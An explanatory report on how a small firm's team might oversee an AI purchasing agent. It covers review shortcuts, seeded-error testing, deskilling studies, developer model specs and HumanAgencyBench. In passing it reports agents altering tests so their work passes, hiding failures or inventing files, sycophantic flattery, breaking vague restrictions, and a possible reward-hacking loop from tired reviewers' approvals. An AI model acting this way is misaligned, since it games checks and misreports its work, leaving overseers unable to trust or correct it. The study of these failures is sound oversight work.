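The developers began supervising the agent before it did anything. Some listed things it must never delete or maintained a file of standing instructions, while others saved effort by keeping the default settings. They then planned the work with the agent, questioning its design, splitting the task into parts they could test separately, and sometimes writing the most important piece of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed, or when explaining a task had become more work than doing it.

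Developers rarely watched the agent as it worked. Those who did mostly skimmed its reasoning, or treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished too quickly to need watching. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work, where the researchers identified four shortcuts. Developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the results for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month before.

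Each shortcut saves time but can fail. He and colleagues found that even a perfect plan can lead to a wrong result. Tests catch only what they cover, and agents sometimes modify them. Skimming may reveal a strange number but not a missing one, such as a delivery charge. People who trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject rely on it most where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two AI systems can agree on a wrong answer, as the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* discovered.

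Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One reason is that developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. An agent that reliably marked what had changed since the last review would remove some of that work.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers and then examined discussions on Reddit. They found that people also save effort by concentrating on planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and turning repeated corrections into reusable instructions. A buyer who has had to correct a price that left out delivery could add a line about delivery to the agent's instructions, instead of hoping to notice the omission next time.

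### Sorting ten actions by the review they need

How much review an action needs depends mainly on whether the firm could undo it and how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting actions. The agent can read files freely, and can edit files within the project because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions go through an automatic check.

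The table sorts ten of the pump firm's actions this way. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column shows how often the agent has to interrupt someone.

| Agent's action | Times | Can the firm undo it? | Stakes | Form of review | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read quotes and data sheets | 24 | Nothing to undo | Low | None | 0 |
| Search old invoices | 6 | Nothing to undo | Low | None | 0 |
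| Remove duplicate files | 4 | Yes, if the agent archives them | Low | Automatic block on permanent deletion | 0 |
| Enter figures in the price table | 12 | Yes | High | Accountant reviews the finished table | 1 |
| Send the standard enquiry | 12 | No | Low | Buyer approves the text and the list of suppliers once, then an automatic check compares each email | 1 |
| Send a standard reminder | 5 | No | Low | Automatic check against wording approved with the enquiry | 0 |
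| Answer a question about order size | 3 | No | High | Buyer confirms each answer | 3 |
| Send a supplier a file | 2 | No | High | Automatic check for other suppliers' prices, then buyer confirms | 2 |
| Draft the recommendation | 1 | Yes | High | Buyer reviews the draft | 1 |
| Accept an offer | 1 | No | High | Agent may not do this, so the buyer does it | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | | | | **8** |

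This arrangement would interrupt people 8 times, compared with 70 if they approved every action. If the automatic checks blocked 4% of the 23 actions they cover, the rate at Cursor, there would be about one block, which the agent might resolve without asking anyone. Questions about missing information would add further interruptions.

The buyer and the accountant can spend some of the time they save on the reviews that remain. Seventy approvals at 16 seconds each would take about 19 minutes, which is enough time for eight reviews of almost two and a half minutes each. The accountant's review should take longer than that, because it includes opening the two cheapest quotes to see whether they cover delivery. Someone can later test whether this review still works by deliberately putting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the table.

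Changing how the agent works can make an action easier to undo. If the agent moves duplicate files to an archive instead of deleting them, nobody needs to approve each move. Grouping actions, however, can increase the harm from a mistake. One wrong sentence in the standard enquiry would reach all twelve suppliers, so the buyer should read that text more carefully than an email to one supplier.

The table will not cover everything. If a supplier asks the agent about payment terms, which are not in the table, the agent should pass the question to the buyer without answering it. The buyer can reply and then decide with the accountant whether to add a row for payment terms.

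## Measuring reliance, and people's skills over time

The pump firm has replaced seventy approvals with eight reviews, and it now needs to know whether those reviews catch errors. The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of the agent's work that people accept unchanged, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the right work. Suppose the agent enters 100 prices, 90 of them correct, and the accountant accepts 90 (all of the firm's figures in this section are illustrative). The accountant may have accepted the 90 correct prices and rejected the 10 wrong ones, or accepted all 10 wrong prices and rejected 10 correct ones.

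*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures of reliance that ignore whether the system was right. The "agreement fraction" is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the "switch fraction" is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Asking people how much they rely on the AI doesn't help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

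### Two rates for advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring reliance with two rates. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

The first rate, relative AI reliance, is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer when the advice was right. The second, relative self-reliance, is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

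Suppose the engineer predicts whether each of a large batch of seals will pass a pressure test, sees the agent's prediction, and then decides again. These are the results for the 60 seals on which they first disagreed:

| Engineer's first answer | Agent's advice | Switched | Kept first answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 10 | Relative AI reliance: 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | Relative self-reliance: 8/20 = 0.40 |

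The engineer accepts most of the good advice, and the firm could reduce the ten needless refusals by showing the engineer how well the agent has done on similar seals. The more serious problem is that the engineer gave up 12 of 20 correct answers after seeing the agent's advice. To prevent this, the engineer could write down the reason for each first answer and check it against the test data before changing anything. A general warning to trust the agent less might help the engineer keep more correct answers, but also lead the engineer to reject more good advice. The switch fraction, 42 of 60 or 70%, would not have shown which problem the engineer has.

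Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in a study of 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right half the time. People who saw plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. For another group, the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. This group had a higher relative AI reliance, at 38.9% (p = 0.05, only just significant), and about the same relative self-reliance, at 69.5%.

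Other explanations have improved one rate but worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice than explanations based on features of the case did. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting bad advice than people who saw no explanation.

A single combined score can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and the difference was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI slightly more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

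Neither rate has an obvious threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their own participants did not meet this standard, because advice did not make them significantly more accurate. Terms also vary between papers, so anyone comparing published figures should check the definitions first. Raees and Papangelis show that what Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance is called "beneficial over-reliance" elsewhere.

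### When there is no first answer

The two rates do not work for most of what an agent does, because a buyer who hands over the whole comparison has no first answer. The agent's work also contains more than one answer. Its table might give eleven correct prices, omit one delivery charge and sensibly leave out a supplier, and the firm may not discover the missing charge until the bill arrives.

One way round this is to seed errors, because whoever plants them knows the right answers. At the pump firm, the buyer could alter a copy of the price table before the accountant reviews it, for instance by removing a delivery charge or listing a price per hundred seals as a price per thousand. The buyer keeps a list of the changes and, before anyone uses the table, corrects any that the accountant missed. Nobody should seed errors in something the agent could send to a supplier.

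Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the agent really makes, including omissions. If they are all spelling mistakes, the test will measure only how well the accountant spots spelling mistakes. The buyer should also count how many correct entries the accountant flags, because someone who flags every entry will catch every error.

The firm can also have people repeat a sample of tasks without the agent. If the accountant works out two of the twelve yearly prices before opening the agent's table, those two prices have a first answer again, and over many purchases the firm could calculate both of Schemmer's rates. This also shows whether the accountant can still do the work, which results achieved with the agent can't show. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated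 how well they would do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a rank correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

A third method compares the override rate, the share of the agent's work that people change or reject, with the agent's error rate. Someone first estimates the error rate by carefully checking a random sample of the agent's entries. If 8% are wrong and reviewers override only 3%, at least 5% of the entries are wrong and got through. If 3% are wrong and reviewers override 8%, at least 5% of the entries were overridden unnecessarily. Equal rates don't show that reliance is appropriate, because reviewers may be changing correct entries and missing incorrect ones, as the accountant could have done with the 100 prices.

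Review time means little unless compared with the difficulty of the work. If the accountant spends 40 seconds on a two-page quote and 40 seconds on a thirty-page one, she hasn't read the longer one properly. But a long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention, as the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues showed.

Finally, the buyer can record who first raised each reason behind the final choice. If every reason in five purchases in a row came from the agent, the three people are approving its decisions without adding much. Counting words or edits would be less informative, because it would miss people who write little but direct the work.

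#### What twenty seeded errors can show

Suppose the accountant catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the accountant's true catch rate could be quite different. A simple way to estimate the range is to add two caught errors and two missed ones, which gives 16 of 24, or 0.667. The standard error is then

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 24) ≈ 0.096,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 48% to 86%.

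If the accountant catches only 11 of 20 errors six months later, the same calculation gives an interval of about 34% to 74%. The two intervals overlap so much that the drop from 70% to 55% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the firm would need about 160 seeded errors in each test, but its table has only twelve prices. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the errors as independent when one bad night's sleep could affect the accountant's results on all 20.

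Even a small test can show that a review has stopped working. If the accountant caught 3 of 20 errors, the interval would run from about 5% to 37%, which is enough to show that something was wrong. The firm could also combine the results of several purchases, as long as the errors remained about equally hard to find.

### How the figures can mislead

A falling override rate can mean that people have become less careful or that the agent has improved. Suppose the agent's developer updates the model in March, and by May the accountant is changing 3% of the prices instead of 8%. If the accountant still catches about as many seeded errors as before, the agent has probably become more accurate.

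Reviewers can also learn to look for the planted errors. If the buyer always puts them in the totals, or always plants them on the first Monday of the month, the accountant will soon know where and when to look. The catch rate will then rise even though just as many real errors get through. A bonus for finding planted errors would make this problem worse. The firm can detect it by comparing the catch rate with the mistakes that surface later, for example in delivery bills. It can also model the next planted errors on those mistakes.

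Measuring people's work can also turn into surveillance. Large organisations can report averages for a whole department, but at the pump firm only the accountant reviews the price table, so any figure about that review describes one person's work. People who feel watched may change what they do in unhelpful ways, as some members of the Google teams did. For example, a reviewer who knows that the firm records review times could leave the table open over lunch to make the review look longer.

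The three should therefore agree beforehand on what they will measure, who will see it and when they will delete it. They should know that some tables will contain seeded errors, but not which ones. They should use the results to improve the review, for instance by making the quotes easier to reach, and not to decide the accountant's pay. If the results could affect pay, the accountant would have a reason to hide mistakes that the others need to know about.

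### Bainbridge's irony

A low catch rate may also mean the reviewer can no longer do the work, or never learned to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained how this happens to people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People lose manual skills they don't use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation.

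Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system learned their skills by doing the work manually, and that their successors will not have had that experience. The pump firm's accountant has compared quotes for years and knows that suppliers often put delivery charges on the second page. A new accountant who has only ever seen the agent's tables would have had no chance to learn this.

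The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. If the argument is right, experienced people will lose skills and new people will fail to acquire them. Researchers have tested these two predictions separately.

### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the system on some dates and not on others. The study looked only at the 1,443 examinations that doctors did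 without it, 795 in roughly the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

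The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed in several ways and that adjustment probably did not remove all the effects of these differences. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, which had 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, even though the second count excludes the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived.

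*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that the average number of adenomas found per examination should have fallen significantly if the doctors had lost skill, but did not. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, almost as much as the share of examinations in which an adenoma was found, which fell by about 21%. But the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient, so a decline of similar size is less likely to be statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change, so if the doctors did miss more, they probably missed mainly the less serious growths.

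#### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

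| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before. But the study can't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to what the Polish study found.

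Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Working with AI may change how people look at the screen, and the change may wear off once they stop. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost nothing because they had never relied on the AI, which had not improved their results.

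Two other studies are more reassuring, though neither is conclusive. In a study by Okumura and others, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

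All of these systems draw a box around a possible growth, and the doctor does the rest of the examination. An agent that compares suppliers does nearly all of the work itself, so people get much less practice. Their skills may decline faster as a result, but nobody has followed a team with an agent for long enough to find out.

### Learning a skill with AI

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers on two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

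The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (a standardised difference of 0.74, p = 0.010). The paper gives this as 17%, though 4.15 of 27 points is closer to 15%. They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the problem was not limited to beginners.

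The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need most for checking an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned how the library worked by fixing these errors themselves.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes on average and scored 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable programmers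 may have chosen the methods that went with higher scores.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need the library for their jobs. It tested a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents require even less participation from users.

AI can also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people who had solved fraction problems with AI then solved 57% of the test problems without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had AI. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%). But the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve enough problems during practice, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI.

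The second experiment corrected this with a test at the start. The gap shrank but was still significant, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the experiment probably measured missed practice and lost motivation more than a loss of skill. Participants also had no financial incentive to answer correctly.

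Checking claims with AI may not teach people to check them alone. In a study reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people became more accurate while they used AI, but their accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims that they judged immediately after using the AI declined over several weeks.

### What might preserve skills

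The most obvious remedy is to have people regularly do some of the work without the agent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. There is some indirect support for this from the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people who put more independent effort into the puzzles while AI was available gained more skill. This is a correlation, and nobody seems to have tested regular unassisted practice by randomly assigning it to teams with agents.

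In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of the examinations without AI after it arrived, far more practice than most offices could make time for, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may also need feedback. A doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out, whereas the accountant can compare a price worked out by hand with the agent's and look up the quote if the two differ.

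Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through the work of supervising agents, mainly to protect their attention, but report no trial of this with agents. Rotation would also spread knowledge, so the pump firm would not depend on one person who can read a quote. But it conflicts with giving each check to the person who understands it best. The firm could compromise by having the engineer do the cost check once or twice a year, with the accountant reviewing it afterwards.

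The evidence for training is stronger when it changes how people use AI to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a 2025 experiment by Bastani and others in secondary-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI help improved students' practice results but made them do worse than other students when they later worked alone. A version that guided students step by step largely avoided this harm. The same paper describes an experiment in which people did better on their own after explanations that contrasted two options than after explanations of only the AI's choice. These remedies have the most direct experimental support, although neither experiment involved an agent or a working team.

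Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to train people to recognise when they are too tired to supervise an agent properly. This is plausible but untested, and it would be of limited use to people who notice they are tired but still have work to approve by a deadline.

An agent could apply the more promising findings by adjusting its help to what a person wants to learn. If the firm hires a junior buyer, the agent could ask the new hire which costs the price should include and give hints before showing its own list. An experienced buyer in a hurry would find this tiresome, so the agent should distinguish between the two.

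The firm can let some skills fade, such as copying prices into a table, but somebody has to be able to read a quote and notice what it leaves out, because the firm's review of the agent's work depends on it. For each purchase, the accountant could therefore work out two prices by hand before opening the agent's table, and write down every cost that the supplier has left unclear. It would take years to collect enough results to reveal a modest decline in this skill, but the exercise would get the accountant to read the second page again.

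## Writing the behaviour into the model and testing for it

The pump firm can instruct its agent to state its assumptions and leave the choice of supplier to the buyer, but it will never think of every instruction the agent needs. A model that tended to behave this way without being told might also do so in situations nobody had foreseen. Developers try to train such tendencies into their models, and some publish documents describing the behaviour they want.

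Training can give a model general habits, but no knowledge of a particular team. A model may avoid making other people's decisions and still not know that the cost check belongs to the accountant. Habits can also fail, whereas an agent that has no means of signing a contract can't sign one, however its developer trained it. The work could be divided roughly like this:

| Conduct | What the model can do | What the team has to say | What the interface can do |
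|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Notice that something is missing | Who can answer | Collect questions so that a person can answer several together |
| Stating assumptions | Mark a guess as a guess | Which guesses would matter most | Show them above the result |
| Leaving decisions to their owner | Recommend something without acting on it | Who the owner is | Block the final action |
| Inviting contributions | Ask what people know before giving a view | Who knows about what | Hide the recommendation until people have answered |

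### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They consider reliance acceptable if it is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

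This standard differs from appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the work is good enough. The pump firm's accountant might be happy, even after long reflection, never to read another quote. That reliance would be acceptable in Anthropic's sense, but it would still be over-reliance if the agent's table left out a delivery charge.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers poor, Claude can object but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should also point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. By the same logic, the pump firm's agent should tell the buyer that B's offer is about to expire, but should not ask B for an extension unless the buyer tells it to.

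Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But a list of faults that make Claude "more annoying and less useful" includes asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks, as well as adding needless warnings and caveats. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, so Claude has to judge when a question is worth asking.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it made the revision because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand what people intend as well as what their instructions literally mean. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's five core values include human agency, which means helping people to understand, choose and act for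 themselves, and care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects two extremes: a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can say so and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as if they had already made it.

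According to Mowshowitz's summary of the revised spec, the model should check in when it expects that the person might not endorse a request on reflection, or when a new opportunity has come up that the person might want. It should also ask for clarification as needed and, if it can, cover several readings of an ambiguous request. An earlier update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. A buyer's mistaken belief that A's price includes delivery would be a false premise.

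OpenAI and Anthropic both use what a person would think on reflection as a guide, and both want the model to raise concerns but leave the choice to the user. They differ more in method, which Mowshowitz describes as principles and rules of action at OpenAI and an emphasis on character and virtue at Anthropic. He also criticises many of the spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about hard cases. A supplier decision involves many hard cases, such as whether to interrupt a busy buyer about a charge that probably doesn't exist.

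#### Whose reflection counts

These passages on reliance and reflection concern one person at a time, and a team's members may disagree even after reflection. The accountant may be content to let the agent check the delivery terms, but the buyer, who answers to the director for the choice of supplier, may not be. An agent that respects decisions within a user's purview still needs to know whose purview that choice falls under. The passages also don't cover how an agent should bring in a colleague who has said nothing.

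OpenAI changed its Model Spec so that users can explicitly override the principle "Control and communicate side effects". Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports an AI model's view that it changes little in practice. The change could matter in teams. A single user who waives a warning usually bears the consequences, but in a team the engineer could tell the agent to stop reporting side effects that the buyer was counting on hearing about.

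Both companies let businesses that build on their models add their own instructions, within limits. The pump firm can therefore put its list of owners in the agent's standing instructions and state that no member may waive a check that someone else owns.

### HumanAgencyBench

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so testing is needed to find out what a model does. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores below don't cover newer ones.

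| Behaviour | What a good response does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the request leaves out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out the one false statement in a dense paragraph, without being asked | 39.6% |
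| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major decision to a user who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a user who wants help without being given the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The researchers built the test mostly with language models. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, based on instructions and a few handwritten examples. It then rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. They sorted these into 500 clusters of similar messages and kept the most central message from each. This gave 500 tests per behaviour, or 3,000 across all six.

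Another model, o3, scored the responses. Each response started with ten points and lost some for each fault on a list. In one test of encouraging learning, a student wanted help understanding a statistical result "without directly explaining it". One model asked guiding questions, suggested a small experiment and kept all ten points. Another scored zero because it lost seven points for explaining the result outright and eleven more for related faults, such as asking no guiding questions.

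To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the responses. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores from o3 agreed moderately with the average human score (0.58), while individual people agreed less well with the average of the others (0.32). These results somewhat support using o3 as the judge, and they also show how much people disagree about which responses support a user's agency.

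#### What the scores showed

Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on this measure. Scores for deferring decisions varied by developer, from an average of 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. They also varied between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

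Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on accepting unusual preferences, at 25.1%. If the pump firm's buyer preferred a supplier in the same town even though it charged more, a model like that might keep steering the buyer back to the cheapest offer.

Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. An update can therefore remove behaviour that users have come to expect, whether or not that behaviour is desirable.

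The low scores for deferring decisions need careful interpretation, because the researchers made the test harder after models consistently left important decisions to the user in early trials. They added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The typical model then hesitated but ended by recommending a course of action. At the pump firm this would often be right, because drafting a recommendation is the agent's job. An agent can recommend a supplier and still leave the choice to the buyer.

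Each test consists of one message in English and one reply, so it can't show what an agent does in the fortieth step of a task. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that an experienced user may prefer the model to guess and answer immediately rather than ask a question. They warn developers against treating the scores as a target, which is sensible because a model could raise its score for clarifying questions by asking one every time.

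### From asking at all to asking about the right thing

A 2024 study found that language models do less than people to establish mutual understanding. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded a rise in clarifying questions, which suggests that this had begun to change by 2025, although the two studies measured different things.

Lindley and colleagues cite later research, from 2025 and 2026, that found subtler failures. Models didn't ask some questions they should have, stated some assumptions but not others, and cleared up ambiguous wording while overlooking a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, an agent comparing unit prices might ask whether "A" means supplier A or column A, but never discover that the buyer wants the lowest total cost. People also contribute to the problem by giving models little feedback, much of it poor.

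Newer tests of clarification, such as HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar, use whole tasks. In HumanAgencyBench an agent can get credit just for asking, but in these tests it also has to use the answer.

The closest newer evidence on leaving decisions to people comes from AM-Bench, where agents often broke restrictions that their instructions left vague. A restriction can reserve a decision for a person, so the firm should write "only the buyer accepts offers" in the agent's instructions, even if the agent's developer has trained it to defer.

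None of these tests has several users with different responsibilities, but a team can write a few of its own. In one, the accountant could tell the agent, "I'm in a hurry, just accept B's offer." The agent should prepare the acceptance if that is useful, then refer the decision to the buyer. The test should use a copy of the firm's files and a mailbox that can't reach any supplier.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they admit they can't do them. They also propose comparing an agent's account of its work with the log of its actions. The pump firm could run a dozen such tests in an afternoon and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

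### When training rewards quick approval

A developer can want a model to support careful review and still train it to do the opposite. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen:

1. People who supervise agents get tired and start to approve work quickly, especially when it reads well.
2. The developer collects these approvals and counts them as signs of success.
3. Training on them favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
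4. This output gives people fewer reasons to stop and check, so they approve even more of it without looking.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever what the developer measures, in this case approval, differs from what the developer wants, which is correct work that someone has examined properly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly without doing what the score was meant to represent.

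A small calculation with illustrative percentages shows when training would start to favour the wrong style. Suppose the agent can write either a careful draft about supplier A that includes a warning that delivery may cost extra, or a confident draft that leaves this out and is wrong.

| Reviewer | Approves the careful draft | Approves the confident draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 40% |
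| Tired | 60% | 95% |

Tired reviewers approve the careful draft less often because it leaves them work to do. If *t* is the share of reviews done by tired people, the careful draft's approval rate is 0.9 − 0.3*t* and the confident draft's is 0.4 + 0.55*t*. The confident draft is approved more often once *t* exceeds 0.5/0.85, or about 59%, and training on approvals would then favour it. If confident drafts also make reviewers less attentive, *t* would rise further.

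The danger therefore depends on how many reviews are careless, and on whether developers train on approvals without checking them.

#### How much of this researchers have observed

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, is good evidence for the first step.

People also appear to reward agreeable systems. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, endorsed users' actions more often than human judges did. Users preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. In another study they cite, researchers examined real conversations with Claude and found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions had drifted from reality. Users tended to rate those conversations favourably. Both studies are about conversations, so their findings may not apply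 to how people approve an agent's plans.

Other research has found agents hiding their failures, for example by making up a file or replacing a source they couldn't reach without saying so. It doesn't show that training on careless approvals taught them to do this. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could hide problems in that part of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential, and nobody has observed all of it. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to train one model on quick approvals and another on audited approvals, then compare how carefully people reviewed each model's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose a simpler check, also untested, of whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires.

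Developers also rely less on human ratings now that they increasingly train models on feedback from other models. That could weaken the loop, because a tired person's approval would count for less. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that developers can then no longer count on human feedback to correct a model either. They accept that training on people's preferences can be useful if developers check the approvals against an independent measure of how good the review was.

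The pump firm doesn't train the model, but it can avoid adding to the problem. If the agent's software prompts the buyer for a rating, the buyer could wait to give one until the first delivery bill arrives. The rating would then reflect whether the table was right rather than how pleasant it was to read.

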